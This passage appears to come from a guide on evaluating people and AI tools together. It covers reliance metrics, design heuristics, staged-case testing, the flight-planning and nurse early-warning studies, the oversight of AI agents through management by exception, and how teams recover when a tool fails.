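Testing people and a tool together may seem pointless if the tool is already better than the people. In the 2024 data, adding people to a stronger AI system made results worse, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites this finding to argue against keeping a human "in the loop" as a formality. A sceptic could conclude that the money should go to better component tests, and that the tool should work without people once it passes. This argument gets stronger as tools improve. In the *AutoAnalysis* data, AI alone beat people alone by a significant margin on decision tasks.

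Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) defend joint testing in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They would keep standalone tests as a low-effort screen, use stand-ins for team tests while a design is changing quickly, and save tests with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment. Their example is a self-driving car, which needs thorough testing by itself but also shares the road with human drivers, has operators who monitor the fleet, and may need a driver to take over at its limits. They also cite Bansal and colleagues, who showed that maximizing a system's standalone accuracy can lower the team's performance, because people struggle to predict a very complex model.

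Part of this case concerns the direction of AI development. Kulveit and colleagues argue that contests between AI and people steer developers towards replacing workers. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) had already made a similar argument for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. This argument is of little use to a hospital deciding about one alert. A better reason for the hospital to test nurses and the alert together is that patients get the joint performance, whatever the tool scores alone, as long as a nurse can override the alert or has to act on it. The sceptic's best evidence also comes from joint tests. Showing that people made the hotel-review tool's results worse required measuring the joint score of 69%.

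After a result like that, an organisation should consider letting the tool act without approval on some cases. It would then have to test that arrangement too, including the people who supply the data and those who take over when the tool fails. Where the law or safety requires a human decision, the most important comparison is between people using the tool and people working alone. A stronger tool tends to bring a larger gain over people alone (*g* = 0.74 in the 2024 review).

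A more serious objection is that joint tests are slow and expensive and that people vary a lot. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect simulated users, though cheaper, to show too little fatigue, bias and diversity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that no widely trusted human simulators exist yet. For a first benchmark, Kulveit and colleagues propose using real software problems under four conditions: people alone, AI alone, both working at the same time, and both working in turns. A control room could also compare working at the same time with working in turns, because a tool that comments while the operator is thinking may have different effects from one that checks the finished decision.

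### How two imperfect checks combine

Organisations often want people and an AI tool to catch each other's errors. Suppose that people alone miss 10% of hazards and the tool alone misses 20%. If their errors are independent and people act on every correct flag, together they miss 10% of 20%, or 2%. But if people miss 60% of the hazards that the tool misses when they use it, together they miss 60% of 20%, or 12%. That is more than people miss alone, so the organisation would do better without the tool.

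The formula for the ward alert can also count misses instead of catches. If *t* is the share of hazards the tool misses, *m* the share of those that people using the tool also miss, and *d* the share of correct flags that people dismiss, the share that the pair misses is

M = t × m + (1 − t) × d

| How people behave with the tool | *m* | *d* | Pair misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent, every correct flag acted on | 10% | 0% | 2% |
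| All their usual misses are hazards the tool misses too | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| They also look less carefully when the tool is silent | 60% | 0% | 12% |
| Errors independent, a tenth of correct flags dismissed | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Out of 100 hazards, people alone miss 10 and the tool misses 20. Even if all 10 that people miss are among the tool's 20, people miss only half of the tool's misses, so 50% is the maximum. Missing the same hazards can therefore cancel the tool's whole benefit, but it cannot by itself make the pair worse than people alone. If people miss 60% of the hazards the tool misses, they must have become less careful because the tool was there.

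People and AI systems share blind spots often enough to worry about. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that they may make the same mistakes if they draw on the same publications, data or accepted ideas. In the triage example, the analysts and the tool may use the same out-of-date list of machines.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) responds to a laboratory safety benchmark whose developers judged current models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that a model that identifies 70% can still help as a redundant check for a researcher who identifies 80%. The argument depends on their errors being independent, in which case both would miss 6% of hazards (20% × 30%). For a tired researcher on a night shift who finds only half the hazards, the same calculation gives 15%, compared with 50% for the researcher alone.

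Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on people acting on the tool's prompts, and that errors are most dangerous when people defer to wrong output, but the calculation leaves out both. With the formula above, the researcher who finds 80% loses the entire benefit if *m* rises from 20% to 67%. Even if the tired researcher missed everything the tool missed, the pair would miss 30%, compared with 50% for the researcher alone. The redundancy argument therefore gets weaker as people catch more on their own.

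False alarms also do more harm than Radpour allows in treating them as mere friction compared with a missed hazard. They lead people to dismiss flags, and in the table above, dismissing one correct flag in ten cancels the whole gain. Radpour is right that a score below 70% doesn't show that a tool is unsafe in use, but by the same arithmetic, a high score doesn't show that it is safe.

Measuring *m* takes many cases. Among 200 hazards, the tool in the example misses about 40. If people miss 24 of those, the estimate of *m* is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 75%, so the evaluator can't tell whether the tool helps or harms. Evaluators can get more cases that the tool misses by staging them.

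### Outcomes, time and effort

The main outcome should be what the work is for, such as whether a deteriorating patient got treatment in time. Agreement with the tool's label is a poor substitute. (How people cope once the tool fails needs separate measures.)

Evaluators should take times from logs or a clock, for everyone inside the evaluation's boundary. Operators' impressions are unreliable. In one randomised trial, software developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Reporting time and quality together also helps. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab writes joint performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. A human-AI pair that catches 96 of 100 hazards at 12 minutes per case is not obviously better than one that catches 94 at 5 minutes, since staff on a busy desk might use the 7 minutes saved to catch something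 else.

Evaluators usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in straight after a task or shift. Respondents rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, typically on scales from 0 to 100. The evaluator then averages the six ratings, with or without weighting them by importance.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies with a total of 2,885 professionals. Most of the studies used this questionnaire or a shortened version. The effect on workload depended on what the tool did. Tools that draft clinical notes from conversations with patients, the subject of thirteen studies, generally reduced workload or burnout. In a randomised trial with 238 physicians, two such products both reduced reported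 workload, but only one significantly reduced documentation time (by 9.5%), so time is not a reliable proxy for workload.

Tools that give clinicians something extra to check did less well. In a paediatric emergency department, average workload rose from 43 to 57 after a sepsis alert arrived. In a German radiology department, workload stayed about the same with a tool for prostate scans, but reading times rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. Some decision aids did help. In simulated emergencies, clinicians reported a workload of 57.1 with a computer aid for massive transfusions, compared with 64.5 with paper.

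The evidence is limited. Gong and colleagues rate their certainty as very low for imaging and decision support. For note-writing tools they rate it as moderate overall, but from very low to moderate on the separate NASA-TLX scales. Many of the users had volunteered to try the tools early. The studies also used versions of the NASA-TLX with different items and ranges, so an evaluator should use the same version at baseline and afterwards. No study used a validated measure of the effort of checking AI output, although that effort is a leading explanation for the extra load. Until one exists, evaluators can at least time the checking.

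Coordination effort rarely shows up in the tool's logs or the operator's questionnaire. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much communication the work needs, how well people and AI understand each other, and how they recover from misunderstandings. In the triage example, the simplest measure is the number of calls between the senior analyst and the analysts, at 5 minutes each. Evaluators should count both people's minutes and record what each call was about. Fewer calls may mean that the summaries are clear, or that people have stopped asking questions.

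### Reliance and the detection of tool errors

Reliance is the extent to which a person's decision follows the tool's output. Many experimenters measure it by how often people agree with the advice or switch to it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, explains why these rates mislead. People may agree because they had already reached the same answer, and neither rate shows whether the advice was right.

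Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that avoid this. Both need the person's decision before and after seeing the advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates the formulas, which in words are:

Relative AI reliance = (cases where the person was wrong at first, the advice was right, and the final decision was right) ÷ (all cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right)

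Relative self-reliance = (cases where the person was right at first, the advice was wrong, and the final decision was right) ÷ (all cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong)

Suppose that analysts decide whether to escalate 200 alerts, with these results:

| First decision | Advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 |
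| Right | Wrong | 25 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 10 out of 25, or 40%. The analysts end up right in 160 cases, compared with 145 before the advice, but the tool alone is also right in 160. Their final decisions agree with the advice 90% of the time. If they had kept their correct first decisions in 20 of the 25 cases where the advice was wrong, instead of 10, they would have been right in 170 cases, more than the tool alone. Agreement would have fallen to 85%, so an evaluator who treated agreement as success would have preferred the worse result.

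A design change can improve one measure and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to keep their own correct decisions when the advice was wrong. Evaluators should therefore report both measures, along with the number of cases used to calculate each.

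Relative self-reliance overlaps with the detection of tool errors. Evaluators should also measure error detection directly, as the share of wrong outputs that people override. This share can be low. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but they made people follow the advice more often whether it was right or wrong, which raises the score as long as most of the advice is right.

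Questionnaires about trust cannot replace these counts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed it, so self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

In operational work, the two-step method may make reliance better than it normally is. Nurses on a ward do not usually write down a diagnosis before they look at an alert. Requiring this makes them think first, and Raees and Papangelis list this kind of forced reflection among the interventions that improve reliance. An evaluator can avoid the problem by giving the same cases to a separate group without the tool, but this shows only how the groups differ, not who changed their mind. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies in the review, so typical scores are weak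 evidence about experienced operators.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object to scoring reliance as yes or no. Clinicians may follow only part of a treatment recommendation, depending on how urgent the case is. A wrong diagnosis from the tool may still prompt a test that helps the patient. Clinicians may also use the tool in ways nobody planned, such as using its explanations to justify a decision to colleagues. And an experiment may give the tool an unrealistic role, such as providing a second opinion before the decision, when in practice its output appears only after the clinician has entered the order.

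Sivaraman and colleagues would keep reliance measures, but they also recommend realistic set-ups and measures of what clinicians are trying to achieve, for example by letting radiologists write a diagnosis in free text instead of accepting or rejecting one. In a live trial, an observer could record whether the operator followed the output fully, followed part of it, used it as a reason to check something, rejected it, or never saw it in time. Suppose an alert wrongly suggests sepsis, and a nurse goes to check and finds internal bleeding. The reliance formulas would count this as correct rejection of wrong advice, or leave it out if the nurse had at first thought the patient was fine. A record of what the nurse did would show that the alert helped. The formulas remain useful for decisions that really are yes or no, such as whether to escalate.

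### Screening the design with heuristics

Evaluators can inspect the tool's design for obvious problems before recruiting anyone for a test. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen rules of thumb for doing so. The usual usability checklists mostly cover whether a product is easy to operate, and these rules extend them to cover whether it helps people and machines work together.

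| What the design should support | Heuristics, in short |
|---|---|
| Detecting events | 1. Signals stand out and differ from one another. 2. Data form patterns that reveal events quickly. |
| Making sense of them | 3. The display matches the complexity and uncertainty of the situation. 4. It sets current data beside past, expected and related data. |
| Adapting | 5. The tool interrupts no more forcefully than necessary. 6. People can take full control. 7. People can do more or less of the work themselves, at the pace required. |
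| Shifting perspective | 8. The big picture and the details are visible together. 9. People can move easily between views. |
| Coordinating | 10. The tool explains how it generally turns data into outputs. 11. It explains the current output. 12. It shows its mode and when that will change. 13. People can predict what it will do. 14. People can see when it has misread the situation, even if it cannot detect this itself. |

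Reviewers score each heuristic from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied) and write down why. For the fourteenth, they might ask whether the summary shows the date of the machine list it used. Scoring the seventh requires arithmetic. With summaries at 7 minutes per alert, managers might let the load rise to 16 alerts an hour, which takes 112 of the two analysts' 120 minutes. The same alerts would take 192 minutes without the summaries, so the analysts could no longer do the work themselves when they distrust the tool. Reviewers can use the baseline to find this problem before anyone runs a trial.

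Jalaeian and colleagues derived a first set of requirements from 120 articles in fields such as human factors, display design and computer science. They revised the requirements after eight practitioners tried them on five designs, and again after another thirteen practitioners each scored two technologies and commented on the wording. The resulting heuristics were clearer and easier to apply, but this process did not show that designs with higher scores lead to better joint performance. Jalaeian and colleagues call for studies of how well the heuristics work in practice.

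An inspection also cannot show how many correct flags people will dismiss, or how carefully they will look when the tool flags nothing. Under the eleventh heuristic, for example, Jalaeian and colleagues expect explanations of the current output to reduce overconfidence and help people check the tool. But in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who saw explanations overrode wrong advice no more often than people who did not. A tool could therefore score 5 for its explanations even if they don't help users catch its mistakes.

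## Testing people and tool together on staged cases

To find out how people behave with the tool, evaluators have to watch them use it. It is better to start with staged cases, which are realistic situations where evaluators arrange for a chosen difficulty to occur, because the hardest cases are rare in live work and mistakes there have real consequences. In the triage example, about one summary in eight leaves out an important fact. If one alert in fifty is a real attack, and omissions are equally common in real attacks and other alerts, analysts will meet a real attack with a faulty summary once in 400 alerts, or about once in six nights. Observing 40 such cases in live work would take more than eight months, and evaluators can stage them much sooner.

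### Building the cases

The difficulties in the staged cases should come from the baseline. The payroll incident, in which the analyst remembered that two machines shared an administrator account, can become a case with two alerts eight minutes apart, two tidy summaries that treat them as unrelated, and an owner who doesn't answer the phone. Other cases can use the slow log search or the out-of-date list of machines.

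For each case, evaluators should write down in advance what makes it hard, what a good response would be, and how soon the response has to come. They need experienced operators' help, but those operators then know the answers and can't be participants. For *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) staged incidents for air traffic controllers. They designed the incidents with controllers, pilots, dispatchers and airline safety officers, and recruited other people as participants.

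Evaluators should vary the difficulty of the case and the correctness of the tool separately. Otherwise, if the tool is mostly wrong on hard cases, they can't tell which of the two caused a bad result. Here are invented results for the share of alerts that analysts judge correctly:

| | Without the tool | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 95% | 98% | 80% |
| Hard cases | 70% | 88% | 30% |

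Someone who tested only easy cases with good summaries and hard cases with bad ones would see a fall from 98% to 30% but could not explain it. In the full table, analysts without the tool lose 25 percentage points when the cases get hard. With a wrong summary, they lose another 40 points on hard cases, compared with 15 on easy ones. The cleanest way to fill in such a table is to give everyone the same case, with the right summary for some participants, the wrong one for others and none for the rest.

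Averages need weighting, as with the busy shifts in the baseline, because staged cases include far more wrong outputs than live work does. If the tool is right on seven hard cases out of eight, the expected score on hard cases is 7/8 × 88% + 1/8 × 30%, or about 81%. That is still better than the 70% scored without the tool, so it would help on average even though scores fall to 30% when it is wrong.

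The wrong outputs should be ones that the tool could really produce. Evaluators can run it on old cases and keep those it gets wrong, since an absurd summary that nobody would believe tests very little. Wrong outputs should also be a minority and appear at unpredictable points. Analysts who have just caught three mistakes will check the fourth summary more carefully than they would on an ordinary shift. (How people respond when a tool's reliability changes over time needs a separate test.)

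If operators normally work in a team, the test should use teams too. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) gave teams a movement task in virtual reality and found that teams with an AI teammate did worse than all-human teams, especially when the task got harder. The people in the mixed teams also communicated less. That task is very different from triage, but a test with single analysts and easy alerts could not detect an effect like this.

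Finally, evaluators should record how participants reason as well as what they decide. Suppose two analysts escalate the payroll alert, one because she remembers the shared account and the other because the summary rates it as urgent. They get the same score, but only the first would have escalated it if the summary had rated it as minor. Evaluators can record participants' screens, interview them afterwards and ask them to think aloud as they work. Thinking aloud may slow people down, so timings should come from sessions without it. People working in teams need less prompting because they have to talk to each other anyway.

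### Early studies of people with fallible tools

Researchers began studying people and AI tools together decades ago. In 1985, Woods asked whether a machine that offers its own solution makes people consider more alternatives or fewer. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge.

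Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. Each pilot had to reroute four flights around bad weather. Ten pilots drew their own routes on a map while the computer worked out fuel, times and altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had all of these functions, and the computer suggested a route automatically as soon as it detected a problem.

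In one case the computer clearly helped. Flying south of a storm meant headwinds, about 3% more fuel and eight extra minutes. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes still went south, and three of them had not looked at the winds. Nineteen of the other twenty pilots chose the better northern route.

The researchers designed another case so that the computer would be wrong. The computer treated weather forecasts as certain, so it suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms over Texas, where summer storms can change quickly. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose this one, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a route and four of the ten who received it automatically. With groups this small, the difference between one and four could easily arise by chance.

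The recordings of pilots thinking aloud are more informative than these counts. Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" on the computer too shallow a label to guide a design. Nine of the ten pilots who received the bad suggestion worked out at least one quite different alternative, more than in either of the other groups. Several then rejected a western route because of moderate turbulence near its end, and accepted the computer's route by default without questioning the forecast.

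An easier case shows how this can happen. Pilots who drew their own routes had to choose each leg of the flight, so they zoomed in on the point where one possible leg came close to the storm. They then considered that the forecast might be wrong, and most chose a wider detour. Of the twenty pilots who could get a route from the computer, eighteen viewed it on a national map, where it seemed fine. Telling pilots to trust the computer less would not have shown them how close the route came to the storm. Layton and colleagues suggest displaying the best route on each side of the storm so that pilots have to compare them, but had not tested this.

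Woods's question therefore has no general answer. In the easier case, no pilot who had computer-generated routes worked out detours on both sides of the storm, while four of those who drew their own routes did. But in the Texas case, the pilots with automatic suggestions explored the most. Layton and colleagues had predicted in general terms that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they admit they did not foresee that this would happen in the easier case. Evaluators who know the tool well can make the same oversight, so the test is worth running even if the result seems obvious.

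All the pilots took the cases in the same order, so some differences between cases may reflect practice. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a companion report to *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system*, describes the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. A modern planner would handle uncertain forecasts much better, but other tools have their own weaknesses, and a display can still draw people's attention away from the information that would reveal them.

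### The envisioned world problem

The pilots' job was much the same with or without the planner. But many AI tools are meant to change the job, so evaluators have to test work that nobody does yet. *Addressing the envisioned world problem* (Miller and Feigh, 2019) lists four difficulties with this, taken from earlier work by Woods and Dekker. People imagine the future work differently, their ideas of it are vague, those ideas may conflict with existing research, and their supporters are too confident that only the intended effects will occur.

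The triage tool could run into all four. The vendor may expect two analysts to check every summary, while the finance department expects one analyst to check a few. Neither has said who will keep the list of machines up to date. Both assume that analysts will spot bad summaries, although people in experiments often fail to override wrong advice. The business case includes only the time saved. An evaluator who tests two analysts on a calm shift has adopted the vendor's assumptions, perhaps without noticing. Running the same cases with one analyst would show what happens under the finance department's plan.

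Miller and Feigh recommend working out the demands of the future work before designing the technology. Some of today's constraints will still apply, and others are predictable. Astronauts far from Earth will have to wait for replies from the ground whatever software they use, and attackers will still strike at night, when the machines' owners are asleep. When design starts with the technology, users tend to work around the tool or reject it, as air traffic controllers did with electronic versions of their paper flight strips. They support this advice with examples and a spaceflight case study, so it is sensible, but they have not compared the two approaches on the same project.

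Dekker and Woods argue that waiting to test a finished tool under realistic conditions makes it much harder to influence the design. In their view, the validity of an early test depends less on a realistic screen than on how well its problems represent the difficulties of the future work and how much relevant expertise its participants have. Early tests therefore need fairly few resources. Experienced operators can, for example, work through a hard incident with printed screens and a draft procedure.

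### Managing by exception

Dekker and Woods used this approach to study "free flight", a proposal from the 1990s to let pilots choose their own routes and take more responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft. Controllers would step in only when something went wrong, an arrangement known as management by exception.

The participants were a flight dispatcher, a pilot and four working controllers who averaged almost 14 years of experience. They prepared with invented pages from future air traffic control handbooks. The researchers then gathered them around a static radar picture, briefed them as if they were taking over a shift, and gave them a problem to solve together under the new rules. The participants marked aircraft movements on the picture as they talked, with no time limit, and the researchers recorded and transcribed the session.

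In the incident that Dekker and Woods describe most fully, an aircraft loses its radio where two streams of traffic cross. The crew had just reported starting to climb, and the aircraft's altitude reporting has failed too, so controllers don't know how high it is. It might land at the nearest suitable airport or continue to its home base.

One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft and spacing them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be a "mad scramble" and might take up twice as much airspace as necessary. Having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance would flood a busy controller with messages. The group considered controlling only the aircraft at the front, but those behind could still move freely and might conflict with them. They could not usefully warn the incoming pilots either, because they did not know what the silent aircraft would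 do. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all, and the group never agreed on a plan.

Controllers have good reason to hesitate, because intervening early and intervening late both cause problems. A controller who steps in early doesn't yet know which aircraft are affected, so the intervention has to cover many of them, which disrupts traffic, adds to the controller's workload and is hard to justify to pilots. A controller who waits for better evidence has little time left to give detailed instructions to a few aircraft while others nearby still choose their own paths. Dekker and Woods argue that training cannot remove this dilemma. Experience may not help much either. A late intervention feels like a close call and pushes controllers to act earlier next time. But after an early intervention they can't tell whether it was needed, so they may drift back to waiting.

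Dekker and Woods studied a single group of six people and did not compare them with controllers working under the existing rules, so the study can't show how often free flight would fail. Other incidents in the series, such as thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, showed the same link between when to intervene and how. The lack of a time limit also strengthens the finding in one respect, since the group still could not settle questions that real controllers would have to settle in minutes.

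People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps without asking, also manage by exception. Suppose an agent investigates security alerts and hands a case to an analyst if it has not solved it after 20 minutes. The analyst then needs 8 minutes to work out what the agent has done. If an attack reaches the backups after 25 minutes, the analyst understands the situation 3 minutes too late. Handing over after 10 minutes would leave 7 minutes to act, but the agent might then hand over 12 cases an hour instead of 3, most of which it would have solved by itself. At 8 minutes per case, one analyst would need 96 minutes to understand the cases that arrive each hour.

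A better alarm does not fully solve this. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, when the process departs from what people expect, from an exception, when somebody judges that whoever is in charge is not coping with the anomaly. An alarm with a fixed threshold can detect many anomalies, but detecting that an agent is handling one badly is much harder. Such alarms also tend to go off too early or too late, and they allow only two ways of working, fully automatic before the alarm and fully manual after it. Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine continuously report how much difficulty it is having with the task, so that the supervisor can ask questions and help before it hands over control.

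An evaluator could test this by staging one incident with the handover at 5, 10 and 20 minutes, with and without a running commentary. The evaluator would mainly measure how long analysts take to understand the situation and whether any useful action is still possible once they do. Few people have run tests like this. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a literature review, found thirteen reports of systems that met its criteria for agentic AI. Only two of the reports evaluated nurses and AI in live work, and the review found no empirical evaluation of who is accountable for the AI's errors.

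### Joint activity testing

A few staged incidents can reveal a problem, but they don't show how performance changes as the work gets harder. The Cognitive Systems Engineering Lab at Ohio State University has been developing a method to measure this, called joint activity testing, since 2020. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe it as measuring people and machine together as the challenge increases, to anticipate how they will respond to untested situations.

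The evaluator chooses a measure of performance and a measure of challenge. Challenge might mean the number of alerts that arrive at once, or how misleading the tool's output is. A simple measure of how misleading the output is would be the gap between the prediction and the outcome. If a tool gives a patient a 15% chance of an emergency and the patient then has one, the gap is 85 percentage points. The evaluator should not rank cases by how well participants do with the tool, because the cases where the tool does harm would then count as hard by definition. The ranking can instead use expert ratings or the scores of a separate group working without the tool.

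The evaluator then runs people through cases across the whole range, including cases where the tool performs well, moderately and badly, and plots performance against challenge. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls the result a joint performance graph. These invented results for the triage tool give the share of correct decisions at five levels of challenge:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
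|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 92% | 88% | 82% | 75% | 67% | 80.8% |
| With the tool | 98% | 96% | 91% | 74% | 50% | 81.8% |

On average, the analysts do slightly better with the tool. But between levels 4 and 5, their accuracy falls by 24 percentage points with it and 8 without it. A sudden drop like this is called brittleness, while a gentle decline suggests graceful extensibility. If accuracy fell by the same amounts again at level 6, analysts would get 59% right without the tool and 26% with it.

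This kind of extrapolation is the most ambitious part of the method, and probably the least reliable. It assumes that people keep working the same way, but Spérandio's air traffic controllers switched procedures as traffic increased. Analysts at level 6 might stop reading the summaries, and their performance might then recover. An evaluator can treat the forecast as a reason to stage some cases at level 6, but should not approve a tool based on it.

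Evaluators also need to graph time or effort alongside accuracy. Analysts might keep their accuracy at 75% at level 4 by spending 25 minutes on each alert instead of 12. The queue would grow, but the accuracy graph would not show it.

*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024), written from outside the lab, reviews the method alongside other approaches to designing for people and AI. McCarthy prefers its focus on team performance, whether designers see the AI as a tool or a teammate, and calls the lab's work promising but "not yet definitive". The lab's largest published experiment came a year later.

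### The nurse experiment

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods tested a hospital early warning tool with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. They summarise the results in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive care cases under varying conditions: no AI help, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations. In every condition they could see the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results.

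Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Their performance was scored as better when they rated emergency patients higher and other patients lower. When the AI's predictions were most correct, participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they performed 96% to 120% worse.

A loss can exceed 100% because the percentages are relative to how well participants told the two kinds of patient apart without AI. Suppose that without AI they rate emergencies 7 on average and other patients 4, a gap of 3 points. A loss of 108% is then a shift of about 3.2 points in the wrong direction, which lowers the rating for a typical emergency from 7 to 3.8, below the average of 4 for other patients.

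Neither the participants nor the algorithm did better on every case. The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants found easy without AI, but participants who saw a misleading prediction on one of these cases consistently misjudged it. In the earlier formula for missed hazards, the tool raised *m*, the share of its misses that people also miss.

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data contradicted the prediction. Annotations alone helped and harmed in the same way as predictions, but the effects were smaller. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) mentions that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which according to Rayo overwhelmed everything else on the screen. A less prominent prediction might do less harm, though it might also help less.

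An average can hide all of this. Suppose a nurse sees nine patients with good predictions and gains 60% on each, and one patient with a misleading prediction and loses 108%. The average gain is (9 × 60 − 108) ÷ 10, or about 43%, and a report that gave only this figure would recommend the tool. At these rates of gain and loss, the average stays positive until about 36% of the predictions are misleading.

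The average also gives every patient equal weight. If the misjudged patient matters five times as much as each of the others, the loss of 5 × 108 exactly cancels the gain of 9 × 60. A hospital might well give an overlooked emergency more weight than that, so it needs to see the results for good and misleading predictions separately and know how often each occurs in its own wards.

### Objections to the nurse experiment

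Most of the participants were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and experienced nurses might be harder to mislead. The researchers allowed for differences in clinical experience in their analysis, and they cite other studies to argue that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from AI mistakes. That argument is reasonable, and the flight-planning study is consistent with it, since the experienced pilots' flying hours had no apparent relationship to how well they did. But twelve licensed nurses are too few to show that nurses with twenty years on a ward would do as badly as students.

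Rayo also cites the number of participants, 462 compared with the lab's usual 20 to 30, as a reason for confidence. Having more participants makes the estimates for these ten patients more precise, but it doesn't make the patients more representative. If only two or three of the ten cases had very misleading predictions, the largest losses depend on what those few patients were like. To say more about patients in general, an evaluator needs more cases, even if each participant sees only some of them.

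The setting was also simpler than a ward, because participants could not examine the patient, ask a colleague or wait half an hour to see what changed. Any of these might have exposed a misleading prediction. The experiment represented remote monitoring, in which staff work from a screen, so it is more relevant to a monitoring centre than to a nurse at the bedside. An evaluator could measure the effect of consulting colleagues by letting some participants consult each other.

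Mistakes in staged cases harm nobody, and people may accept advice too readily when nothing is at stake. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* raises this possibility about its own experiments, in which people compared faces and did much worse when the AI was wrong. Morey and colleagues say their follow-up analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, rather than being careless or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. If so, higher stakes alone would not protect patients. Only live work, such as a randomised trial of an early warning system in a hospital, can show how often such misjudgements reach them.

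The developers of joint activity testing admit that it takes a lot of time, money and expertise. They say that testing people and AI together is currently the only reliable way to predict their effects in real work, and they are writing software and a simpler guide to make it easier. They have an interest in the method, which their university promotes for commercial use, and most of the evidence for it comes from their own lab. Still, the flight-planning study, which used a different method and a different kind of tool, also showed that the way a computer presents its suggestions affects what people notice.

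Developers can misuse test results by fixing only the failures they reveal. Morey and colleagues warn that every test misses some weaknesses and that fixes can introduce new ones, so they would put more effort into helping people recognise and recover from errors. A retest therefore needs new cases. If the vendor corrects the summary of the payroll alert, analysts will pass that case, but another shared account may still mislead them.

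A small early test can keep the cost down. With six analysts, a problem that affects 30% of users has an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of showing up at least once, and the evaluator can fix it before paying for a larger test. A problem that affects 5% of users has about a 26% chance of showing up, so six analysts who all do well are weak evidence that the tool is safe.

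## Testing how people cope when the tool fails

Staged cases usually mix a few wrong outputs into mostly good ones. But a tool can also get worse and stay worse, or stop working altogether. In *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, a hospital study of software that looks for fractures in children's X-rays, the tool was unavailable on about 16 study days because of failed hard drives, accidental server shutdowns and firewall problems. These faults were all in the hospital's own equipment, so no component test of the software could have revealed them.

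### Why averages say little about surprise

Rare failures barely affect an average. If the triage tool fails for four hours in a 30-day month, it is down for 0.6% of the time. What those hours do to the desk depends on how much spare time the analysts have. Without the tool, the two analysts can handle 10 alerts in their 120 minutes per hour. With it they can handle more, so managers may raise the load (the table assumes 7 minutes per alert and ignores the time spent correcting bad summaries):

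| Alerts per hour | Minutes used per hour with the tool | Alerts waiting after a four-hour outage | Time to clear them once the tool is back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 0 | None |
| 12 | 84 | 8 | About 1.5 hours |
| 16 | 112 | 24 | 21 hours |

The desk that handles 16 alerts an hour has the best monthly figures but needs almost a day to recover. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods (2018) claims that this is a general pattern. He argues that as organisations make their systems faster and more interdependent, average performance rises, but large collapses also make up a growing proportion of outcomes. He supports this with theoretical work on optimised systems and with case studies, which don't show how often any particular desk will collapse.

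### Limits, saturation and help from neighbours

According to Woods's theory of graceful extensibility, every person, team or department has limits to what it can adapt to, because resources are finite and conditions keep changing. Some events will fall outside those limits. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, adds that the limits move and that people easily become overconfident about where they are.

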